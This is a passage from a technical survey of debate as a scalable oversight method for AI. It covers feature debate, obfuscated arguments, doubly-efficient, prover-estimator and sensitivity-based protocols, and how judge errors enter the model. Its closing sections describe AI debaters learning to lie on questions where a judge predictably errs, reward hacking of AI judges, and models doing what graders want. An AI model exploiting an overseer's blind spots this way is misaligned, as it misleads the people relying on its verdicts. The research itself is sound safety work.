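| 2 | 5 | 2 | 8 to 1 for | 0.89 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 to 1 for | 0.67 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 to 1 against | 0.11 |

The true answer is 0.11, but a two-round debate gives 0.89. The error is 6 units of evidence, the amount against the drug that Bob had no time to present. In general, the error is the difference between the two sides' unused evidence. A short debate can therefore be accurate if the unused evidence is balanced, but it does badly when a few strong arguments oppose many weak ones.

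Kovařík and Carey also show how to estimate the error during a debate if debaters present their strongest evidence first. Each remaining argument can then be no stronger than the last one from the same side. In the two-round debate, an observer who knew that only ten observations mattered could infer that the six unseen ones were worth at most 2 units each, which bounds the error at 12. However, the order does not affect the payoffs, so debaters have no incentive to start with their strongest evidence, and the bound fails if they save it for the end.

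### When each statement says only a little

A single statement may also reveal only part of a feature, such as the city someone lives in but not the full address. In this version, each statement reveals one more binary digit of one feature. For a feature between 0 and 1, one statement might reveal that it is above 0.5, and the next that it is below 0.75.

To get a guarantee, Kovařík and Carey assume that later features matter less. Feature i has weight 1/2ⁱ, and f can change by at most L times the weighted change in the features, where L is now a constant and not the end of an interval. Either debater can then narrow down the possible worlds alone, by revealing more digits of the features with more weight. After n(n + 1)/2 rounds, their argument shows that the error is at most:

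L × (n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.5L after 3 rounds, 0.19L after 10, and 0.006L after 55. The published bound for N rounds is L/2^⌊√N⌋. For some short debates it is somewhat tighter (0.125L after 10 rounds, for example), but the last step of the proof does not justify it there. Even so, the debate gets close to the truth long before the judge has seen everything. But someone has to know in advance which features matter most, and in most practical disputes that is part of what the debaters disagree about.

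### A judge with a biased prior

So far the judge has known the true distribution of worlds. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts from a different distribution but otherwise updates correctly. They do not analyse this case in detail, but they warn that with such a judge, failures otherwise confined to rare worlds might become the norm.

In the machine example, suppose that each part works 99% of the time, while the judge still believes the figure is 50%. A five-round debate still fails by ending at 0.03 whenever all ten parts work, but that now happens in about 90% of worlds instead of one in 1,024. A ten-round debate would fix this, because Alice could show every part and the judge's expectations would no longer matter.

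A debate may not correct a judge's mistaken starting view of the answer itself. In the drug example, all the evidence together should move a judge from even odds to 8 to 1 against the drug. A judge who started at 8 to 1 in its favour would finish at even odds, and the debaters would have nothing left to reveal. These two calculations extend the published definition and are not results from the paper.

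Human judges can at least partly overcome wrong initial beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well, then had them read a debate between two copies of an AI model with assigned sides. People's accuracy rose from below chance (41.3%) before the debate to above chance (57.6%) afterwards. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

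### Claims about more than one feature

The debaters in this model can only point to individual features. In a real debate they could make higher-level claims, as in the earlier dispute over whether a patch of green was a cat's eye or grass. Each claim commits the debater to what many pixels show, and the debate can then narrow to a pixel where the two claims conflict. Kovařík and Carey regard such claims as critical to the success of debate and list their absence as a limitation.

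They suggest modelling them with a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on its parents. The question would be the value of one node, and debaters could make claims about the others, such as "this patch is an eye". The arrows would show how a claim about one node bears on the rest. In the same paper, they caution that these networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use, so the approach may be more useful for theory than for running debates.

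Allowing claims about several features at once would remove some of the failures above. In the machine example, Alice could claim that all ten parts work and challenge Bob to name a broken one. Bob could only name a working part, which the judge could check. For an exclusive-or of eight features, Alice could require Bob to say whether each half contains an odd or even number of 1s. If his overall answer is false, at least one of these claims must be false, and Alice can ask him to divide that half again. After three divisions, they disagree about a single feature. Irving and colleagues describe the same halving procedure for counting prime numbers. These failures therefore come from the limited statements that feature debate allows, not from the questions alone.

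Some such failures might still occur. Some claims may not divide into parts that the judge can check, and an honest debater might not know which part of a false argument is wrong, as with obfuscated arguments.

### Misleading the judge with true statements

In feature debate, the debaters influence the judge only through true evidence, so none of their influence counts as manipulation in the sense used earlier. The judge can still end with an estimate of 0.89 when the true answer is 0.11. Fact-checking cannot prevent this, because every statement is true. The error arises because the debaters can make only a limited number of statements and the judge does not consider why they chose these ones.

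*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) studies a similar judge, who averages the evidence presented by two opposed advocates without correcting for how they selected it. In the paper's example, one observation in five has the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low estimate and shows only 4s. If both show the same number of observations, the judge estimates the average as 6.5.

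Cao and Sun correct this by changing the rules instead of the judge. Each advocate receives slots tied to particular observations and can only fill a slot with its observation or leave it empty. With many observations, the first advocate fills a fifth of the slots and the second fills four fifths, so the judge sees an average of 5. The rarity of 9s now limits their influence. Feature debate has no such limit, since a debater can use every turn to present the strongest evidence available. Tying each turn to a randomly chosen set of features might help, although nobody has analysed that version.

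A judge who knows how the debaters select evidence can sometimes learn more than the evidence itself contains. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an example that amounts to classifying pairs of neighbouring numbers. Pairs such as 1 and 2 or 3 and 4 belong to one class, and pairs such as 2 and 3 or 4 and 5 belong to the other. A pair that contains 3 could therefore belong to either class. But if the honest debater reveals 3, and the judge knows that this debater always reveals the smaller number, the judge can infer that the other number is 4. The judge will then be right whether the opponent repeats the 3, reveals the 4 or stays silent. A judge who ignored how the evidence was selected would remain undecided unless both numbers were revealed.

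The paper presents this as a problem because its purpose is to find features that explain a classification, and here the judge reaches the right answer from a feature that explains nothing on its own. The method also depends on the honest debater following a convention that the judge knows, and it is unclear what that convention would be in an open-ended debate.

Heckett and Conitzer's rules favour the side with more arguments to choose from. In the drug example, eight weak observations outweigh two strong ones, so the right side would usually win under these rules.

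People probably fall between the naive judge and the fully strategic one. Cao and Sun read the experimental evidence as showing that people are sceptical about selected evidence, but not sceptical enough. If so, feature debate exaggerates how far selection alone would mislead a human judge, but the judge would probably still err in the same direction.

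## Debate protocols with proven guarantees for limited judges and debaters

In feature debate, the judge weighs all the evidence that the debaters reveal. Protocols based on complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and communication a problem requires, can give the judge a smaller task. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small question, a person answers it, and fixed rules turn that answer into a verdict. Researchers have used this approach to prove how often the correct answer wins, even when nobody could check the whole answer directly.

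### The human-judgement oracle

This model replaces the person with a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers a short yes-or-no question in one step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the example of asking whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw.

A fixed procedure called the verifier reads parts of the debate, asks the oracle a few questions, and accepts or rejects Alice's claim. The debaters can also consult the oracle. Their access to it represents their ability to predict what people would say. Only the verifier's questions go to a real person, so only they count as human effort.

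Classic results in computer science show that a single powerful system can prove very hard claims to a weak verifier if the verifier has exact code for the task. These results use the mathematical structure of the code, and they fail in general when the task includes calls to a black box, such as a human's judgement. Adding a second, competing debater makes it possible to verify such tasks.

A debate protocol, meaning a full set of rules for the game, needs two guarantees:

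- **Completeness:** if Alice's claim is true and she argues honestly, she wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if Alice's claim is false and Bob argues honestly, she wins with probability at most s, whatever she does.

Here c must be above 1/2 and s must be below 1/2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the honest debater's computing time but not the opponent's. This turns the 2018 proposal's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, into a condition one can prove or disprove for a given protocol.

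Even a small advantage is enough, because the verifier can repeat the debate and take the majority outcome. If the honest debater wins 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time. The guarantees also imply that the judge's accuracy p in the answer game is above 1/2, so giving the true answer is the dominant strategy. That last step follows from the definitions, but the paper does not state it.

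### Unlimited debaters and the 2018 result

Irving and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in 2018. Their judge is an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the table, ∃x means "Alice has a statement x such that" and ∀y means "for every reply y by Bob".

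| Debate | When Alice wins | Class of questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | H(q) | P, which the judge can answer alone |
| One statement by Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP, which have a proof the judge can check |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues show that for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play leads to the right answer.

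Their example of counting primes shows how a long calculation becomes a short debate. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only two, so he challenges her claim about that half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. Two splits later, she has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check whether it is.

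A range of numbers up to 200 bits long contains about 10⁶⁰ numbers, but 200 splits are enough. However, Bob must know the true count in each half to challenge the right one, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 10³⁰ steps for this range.

The equilibrium concept is optimal play, in which each debater gives the best reply to whatever the other says. Bob has a winning reply at every turn if Alice lies, but none if she tells the truth. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

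### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is false without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They ran debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a false argument whose mistake the honest debater couldn't find.

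The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above X. Bob can quickly test that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But he can't tell which one without knowing where the factors are, and finding them is infeasible. If Alice keeps splitting the range, Bob has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor.

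The judge cannot simply side with Bob when he insists there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a long, correct proof. In either case, almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is so obviously harder than testing whether a number is prime, but the physics arguments had no such obvious sign of a mistake.

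They describe a general recipe for building these arguments. The dishonest debater chooses many sub-claims, each of which is substantial enough to support their answer, probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The result is a large collection of plausible claims, some of them false, from which almost anything follows.

Honest arguments did not look very different. Two honest arguments about physics had reached 20 to 30 steps before the debaters finished expanding them. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the final steps, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

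Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would be likely to expose a flaw. The argument must therefore either be short or be robust enough that it is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which have proofs short enough to write out and check, with some randomness allowed in the checking. This falls far short of the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer even when they could not write out an argument for it that a layperson could follow step by step.

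The later protocols deal with obfuscated arguments by limiting what Alice may argue or what Bob has to know.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by making Alice write everything down:

1. Alice writes out each step of her work, including her prediction of every human judgement it depends on.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking the oracle at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right.

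Bob can check each step of Alice's work himself, so he can find any mistake she makes. If the work takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

"Doubly efficient" refers to the limits on both the honest debater's time and the verifier's. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which a debater or the verifier questions a copy of a debater that cannot communicate with the original. With a language model, this can be done simply by removing the earlier messages before asking the question.

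People do not all give the same answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to an oracle whose answers are random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob does not object, the debaters jointly generate a random number to decide which answer to use, so that neither can choose it.

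This version needs an extra condition, because small errors can add up over a long calculation. If Alice's predictions are each off by 0.1 percentage points over 1,000 steps, the final result could be badly wrong even though no single step looks suspicious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that changing every human probability by at most δ changes the final probability by less than Kδ. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T.

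That number can still be very large. The published protocol's formula for the number of samples gives about 20 million human answers when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using somewhat different constants. The result describes how the required work grows, and the constants would have to be far smaller for practical use.

The protocol also works when Alice has to find a solution herself. She proposes one, such as a plan for the caffeine review with reasons for each step, and then writes out the work of checking it. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate without people and trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. In the 2018 proposal, the trained system could give its answer without a debate.

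The main limitation is that there must be a complete argument that people could check. An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow, while the version they can follow is much too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers expanding only the steps that Bob challenges. If the system's argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can check, the full version has a million steps. Expanding only one of them would reduce the total to 2,000. But Bob must know which of the original 1,000 steps is wrong, so the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

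### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob express uncertainty instead of requiring him to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely the sub-claims are to be true. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version corrects its main theorem.

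1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. Alice gains or loses reward depending on how these probabilities fit with Bob's earlier one.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the last level, the verifier compares Bob's probability with human judgement instead.

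Suppose Bob first says that a claim is 90% likely, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply that it is 60% likely. Alice gains an average of 0.3 times the round's weight if she said his first estimate was too high, and loses the same amount if she said it was too low. So Alice has to know in which direction Bob is wrong.

This makes obfuscation much less effective. Suppose exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each has a 10% chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to about 0.01. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to find the false sub-claim or lose.

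#### The stability condition

Honest arguments can fail too, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many sub-claims at once. The protocol therefore needs a condition called ρ-stability. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a ρε chance of being wrong.

An argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims to be true is very unstable. If exactly one sub-claim, chosen at random, is false, each has a 1% chance of being false, but the conclusion is certain to fail. The argument's ρ is therefore 100.

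The earlier version's error was in this definition, which limited changes in conditional probabilities. The corrected version limits changes in marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim on its own. The example of the 100 sub-claims, which is not from the paper, shows how much this can matter. The marginal probability that the last sub-claim is false is only 1%, but if the other 99 are true, the conditional probability that it is false is 100%. A definition that allowed only small conditional changes would ignore this way for the argument to fail. Chen, Li and Xun, the corrected version's last three authors, found and fixed the error.

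#### What the corrected theorem guarantees

The weights make later rounds count more. With ρ = 4 and three levels of sub-claims, the reward for the opening answer has weight 1/256, and the following rounds have weights 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob lies at first and moves towards the truth later, Alice gains more from his inconsistency than she lost earlier. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and whose arguments are stable therefore expects a reward of at least 1/256, whatever Bob does.

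The theorem's soundness guarantee is that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to about her accuracy times 1/256, using only a limited amount of computation beyond hers. If Alice answers correctly 90% of the time, she can expect little more than 0.9/256. The bound holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. When no stable argument exists, a true claim may fail, but false claims still gain nothing on average.

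Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob's strategy depends on hers, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If, on all but a small share of questions, her arguments are stable and she can answer the sub-claims, she gives the correct answer with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium, even if the debaters' strategies are only approximately optimal. For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01, and with the weights above, each condition can then fail on at most about one question in 25,600.

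The soundness guarantee is an average over questions, so Alice may still win with a false answer to a particular one. The bound on Bob's computation also grows as 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, so q has to stay small. The proof that a suitable Bob exists constructs him through repeated corrections that require knowing the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure. Training would have to find a similar strategy some other way, and they suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

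### A debate based on sensitivity

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol that works for the same class of problems. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her sub-claims:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides it into q sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into her original answer.
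3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice then has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After d levels, a person answers the remaining question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

#### The majority-vote example

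Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. She says two-thirds of them do. If the true share is at most half, she must have wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds she counted, so he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one of her false sub-claims. The sensitivity is the inverse of this minimum chance, 4.

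The general measure is fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if all were reversed. Bob gives each sub-claim a nonnegative weight, making the total as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This minimum total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

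Alice counts 66 of the 99 papers as support, so at least 17 of those 66 must change before the majority does. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the rest zero. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, close to the 4 in the example.

The weights can differ. Suppose the conclusion also requires one particular dataset to be genuine. If that sub-claim is false, the conclusion fails whatever the papers show, so the sub-claim needs a weight of 1. The total weight rises to about 4.9, and Bob would check the dataset about 20% of the time. Li and colleagues define this calculation, but the dataset example is new.

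When Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would produce the true conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which answers are false. Alice must then defend that false answer, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, she is caught with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

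With three levels and 99 sub-claims at each, the full argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 small questions. With a sensitivity of 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate. The table compares this with more fragile arguments of the same size. The last column is calculated from the guaranteed chance of a catch:

| What Alice claims at each level | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of a catch in one debate | Debates needed for a 99% chance |
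|---|---|---|---|
| About 2/3 of the papers support her, and she needs a majority | 4 | 1 in 64 | About 290 |
| 50 of the 99 papers support her, and she needs a majority | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 580,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and she needs all of them | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |

Each debate requires only one human judgement, so the first kind of argument is practical to check and the others are not. With the limit ρ set at 4, Alice would lose immediately for making either fragile argument, even if her conclusion were true. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable because an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements should not fail when one of them is wrong. But a long mathematical proof does fail when one step is wrong. For their own protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims and using debate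 for the rest.

#### Dominant strategies

If Alice can answer every sub-claim and find an argument with sensitivity at most ρ, she always wins by being honest, whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her. If she lies, Bob's random choices will almost certainly expose the lie once they have repeated the debate enough times, whatever strategy she uses. Li and colleagues call honest play dominant for both debaters.

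For Bob, this is only approximately true. In a single debate, he could do better than 1 in 64 if he knew where the lie was. But after enough repetitions, he is so likely to win that no other strategy could improve his chances much.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he may have to learn a new one whenever hers changes. Here the same rule works for Bob whatever strategy Alice uses. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, although their results are theoretical. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, so Alice cannot compensate for lying on a few questions by answering the others honestly.

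A single win is still weak evidence that Alice is honest, because a lying Alice may win 63 times out of 64. But if people always judge the final question correctly, even one loss proves that she lied or that her argument was too sensitive.

#### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They consider an argument with d levels, each with sensitivity at least ρ, that ends in distinct questions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as one checker who can see the whole argument and ask the oracle m questions. For any such checker, another possible set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ.

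The proof relies on a sensitive block that the checker rarely examines, which must exist because a checker with few questions cannot examine every block often. If the human answers in that block were different, the conclusion would be false, but the checker would probably not notice. To be right at least 95% of the time in both situations, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, it needs at least 58.

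This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the verifier asks only one question, because the lower bound also counts the questions Bob answers by predicting human judgement. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob may have to go through all 970,299 of these questions to find the one to show the judge.

The bound applies only if human judgement is a black box. Better protocols would therefore have to use some knowledge of how people judge, or something else the model leaves out. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as the classic proofs require, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

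### How little of a debate the judge has to read

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Bob can find any mistake himself, and the remaining limit is the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this time as the number of bits the judge must read from the question and the debate.

One protocol represents the task as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The verifier reads only that gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this is log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

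By the main theorem, a verifier that reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice that depends only on the question's length. So a verifier needs to read very few bits to settle any problem that the 2018 debate can solve.

The verifier cannot read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the verifier must read at least log₂ n bits, because with fewer, it could never reach some parts of the question. Letting the verifier make random choices lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

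The paper concludes that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is, but this figure is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. For a circuit with n² gates, where n is the length of the question in bits, the formula gives about 43 queries, which is still tiny compared with a million.

A procedure reads these bits without human judgement, and most of them only identify the gate that Bob is challenging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the verifier would need if the debaters had limited computing power or the task included questions about human values.

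### Proofs without an opponent

Debate requires an opponent able and willing to expose a false claim. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask when a single AI system can prove its answer instead. An earlier result shows that this is not always possible for tasks that use an oracle. For example, if the conclusion depends on every human judgement being right, the verifier has to check all of them.

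Chen, Kalai and Xi found two exceptions. The first is a robust task, in which the conclusion stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgements change. In their most efficient protocol for this case:

1. The system lists all the questions that the task would put to people, with its predicted answers. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
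2. It proves, again with cryptography, that the task would reach the claimed conclusion if these answers were right.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random and asks people those questions.

The number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε, however long the list is. For example, if more than 5% of the answers were wrong, 90 random checks would miss every mistake only about 1% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the system lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. Another version works against unlimited computing power, but may need more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

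In the second exception, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. Checking one random point is then enough, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no obvious way to convert human judgement.

If a conclusion is robust, meaning it survives changes to any fraction ε of its evidence, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. Li and colleagues note that their condition is more flexible, because Bob can check important sub-claims more often than others. Alice can also build the argument as the debate proceeds, whereas the single-system protocol needs an exact description of the whole task at the start.

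Random checks can replace an opponent when an argument can tolerate many mistakes. An opponent is most useful when a few errors would overturn the conclusion, but only if it can find those errors.

### How the protocols change the causal graph

None of these papers uses causal graphs, but one can translate their protocols into the 2019 diagram. In that diagram, every statement has an arrow to the verdict, J, and the judge may respond to the statements in any way. The protocols divide J into three parts: the question the person is asked, the person's answer, and a fixed rule that uses this answer to produce the verdict.

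| Part of the graph | The 2019 diagram | The oracle protocols |
|---|---|---|
| From statements to the person | The person may respond to anything the debaters said | The statements affect the person's answer only by determining the question |
| From the person to the verdict | The person decides who won | A fixed rule compares the person's answer with the debaters' claims |
| Information links between statements | A debater can use everything said so far | Cross-examined copies do not see earlier messages |
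| From the judge's state to the answer | Possible, though not drawn | Absent, because the oracle's answer depends only on the question |

The fixed rule also limits how much a debater can mislead by selecting evidence. In feature debate, Alice could present two strong observations and leave out the rest. In the majority-vote example, she has to say whether each of the 99 papers supports her, and the rule counts them all, so the person never has to form an overall impression of the evidence.

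Prover-estimator debate also needs new arrows to the rewards. In the 2019 diagram, the statements affect the rewards only through J. In this protocol, the rewards in every round except the last depend directly on Bob's probabilities and on what Alice said about them, with no human judgement in between.

In the extended graph, manipulation worked through B, the judge's state. A correct oracle, however, always gives the same answer to the same question, regardless of what came before, so the arrow from B to the verdict disappears. Debaters then have no control incentive on B, because no path leads from their decisions through B to their reward.

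The debaters still have an incentive to influence which question the person receives. But a correct oracle gives the true answer to every question, however a debater words it, so this influence can only change which claim gets checked. The random oracle in doubly-efficient debate has no path through B either, because the probability of each answer depends only on the question.

The protocols remove some of these influences, for example by showing the person one step instead of the whole debate. But they do not remove the arrow from B to the person's answer, which the proofs assume is absent. A debater who words the final question so that a tired or trusting person gets it wrong is using a causal path that the model omits.

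## How the judge's errors enter the model

The oracle protocols treat a person's answers as correct by definition. Even Li and colleagues, who penalise arguments that a few wrong sub-claims could overturn, take the answer to the final question as the truth. Real judges make mistakes, and how many false answers a debate produces depends both on how often they err and on whether the debaters can predict which mistakes they will make.

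### A judge who is wrong on one question in five

The following example is a new calculation, not a published result. It uses the answer game described earlier, where telling the truth is the dominant strategy if the judge sides with the true answer more than half the time. When both debaters give the same answer, the system adopts it without a debate. In every version below, the judge would side with the false answer on 20% of questions.

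Suppose first that the judge's errors are independent noise, so that each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the question. The true answer would win any disagreement with probability 0.8, so both debaters give it. They always agree, and the system never adopts a false answer.

Now suppose that the judge has a blind spot, a fixed 20% of questions on which the judge always favours the false answer. If the debaters cannot tell which questions these are, they still give the truth a 0.8 probability of winning, so both tell the truth again, even on the questions in the blind spot.

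If the debaters can tell exactly which questions fall in the blind spot, a truthful debater is certain to lose to a lying one on those questions. Both debaters therefore lie on them, and the system adopts a false answer 20% of the time.

An imperfect warning of the judge's errors can do more harm than perfect knowledge of them. Suppose both debaters see the same signal, which is right 90% of the time both inside and outside the judge's blind spot. It correctly flags 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all questions and gives false alarms on 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After a warning, the chance that the judge will err is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, so both debaters lie whenever they see one, which is on 26% of all questions. This is more than the judge's own error rate of 20% because it includes the 8% of questions on which the judge would have backed the truth.

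For a signal with accuracy a, lying after a warning pays only if 0.2a is greater than 0.8(1 − a), which means an accuracy above 80%:

| Accuracy of the shared signal | Chance that the judge errs after a warning | Questions on which both debaters lie |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43% | 0% |
| 81% | 52% | 31% |
| 90% | 69% | 26% |
| 95% | 83% | 23% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

Once the signal is good enough to act on, improving it further reduces false answers because it raises fewer false alarms. The most harmful signal would flag every question in the blind spot and almost as many outside it, causing the debaters to lie on nearly 40% of questions. No signal could make them lie on more, because the judge has to be wrong on more than half of the questions they lie about.

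### The information link from the judge's bias

A diagram of this game needs a node for whether the question lies in the judge's blind spot. An arrow runs from this node to the verdict, whether or not the debaters know about the blind spot. The signal adds a second path, from the blind spot to the signal and then along information links to both debaters' answers. Hidden and visible blind spots affect the judge in the same way and differ only in these links. Independent noise cannot have such a link because it arises when the judge decides, after the debaters have chosen their answers.

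Neither debater profits from the signal, because they always agree and so each still gets 0 on every question. But against an opponent who heeded the warnings, a debater who ignored them and always told the truth would lose on 18% of questions and win on 8%, for an average loss of 0.1 per question. Competition therefore pushes both to use the signal. Because they never disagree, the judge never gives a verdict, so a record of past verdicts would not reveal the blind spot.

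The calculation assumes that both debaters know the true answer and the signal's accuracy, that they care only about winning, and that no argument can move a question into or out of the blind spot. It also assumes that they share one signal. If each had an independent signal with 90% accuracy, both would lie on 17% of questions and they would disagree on 18%. The judge would get a fifth of those disagreements wrong, so the system would adopt false answers on about 20.6% of questions.

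Some evidence suggests that AI debaters use what they know about a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), researchers described to each model a judge whose views conflicted with the model's prior beliefs. The models tended to defend the position that matched the judge's views. The questions were subjective, so the experiment does not show that the models would have given an answer they knew to be false. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested also often did what they believed their grader wanted when users or developers wanted something else.

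### Random and systematic error

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic error. In the answer game, a debater who defends the truth in a disagreement receives 1 if the judge decides correctly and −1 if not. If the judge errs at random 20% of the time, that debater averages 0.6 on every kind of question, so training still favours the truth on all of them, but more slowly than with a perfect judge.

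If the judge is instead always wrong on one kind of question in five, the average reward for honesty is 1 on four kinds and −1 on the fifth. Training on these rewards teaches the debaters to lie on the fifth kind, even if nobody has told them about the judge's weakness. A blind spot can stay hidden only if nothing the debaters observe about a question predicts it, which is unlikely when a capable system trains on many thousands of verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 paper that uses AI judges, describes hacking the judge as the default outcome with current models unless the rules restrict the debaters.

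Errors can also be random in each case while their rate varies systematically between questions. Suppose the judge is wrong 60% of the time on a quarter of questions and about 7% of the time on the rest. The overall rate is still 20%, and nobody can predict any particular verdict with certainty, but both debaters would lie on every question in that quarter. Debaters would lie whenever the error rate exceeds one half, given everything they can observe about the question.

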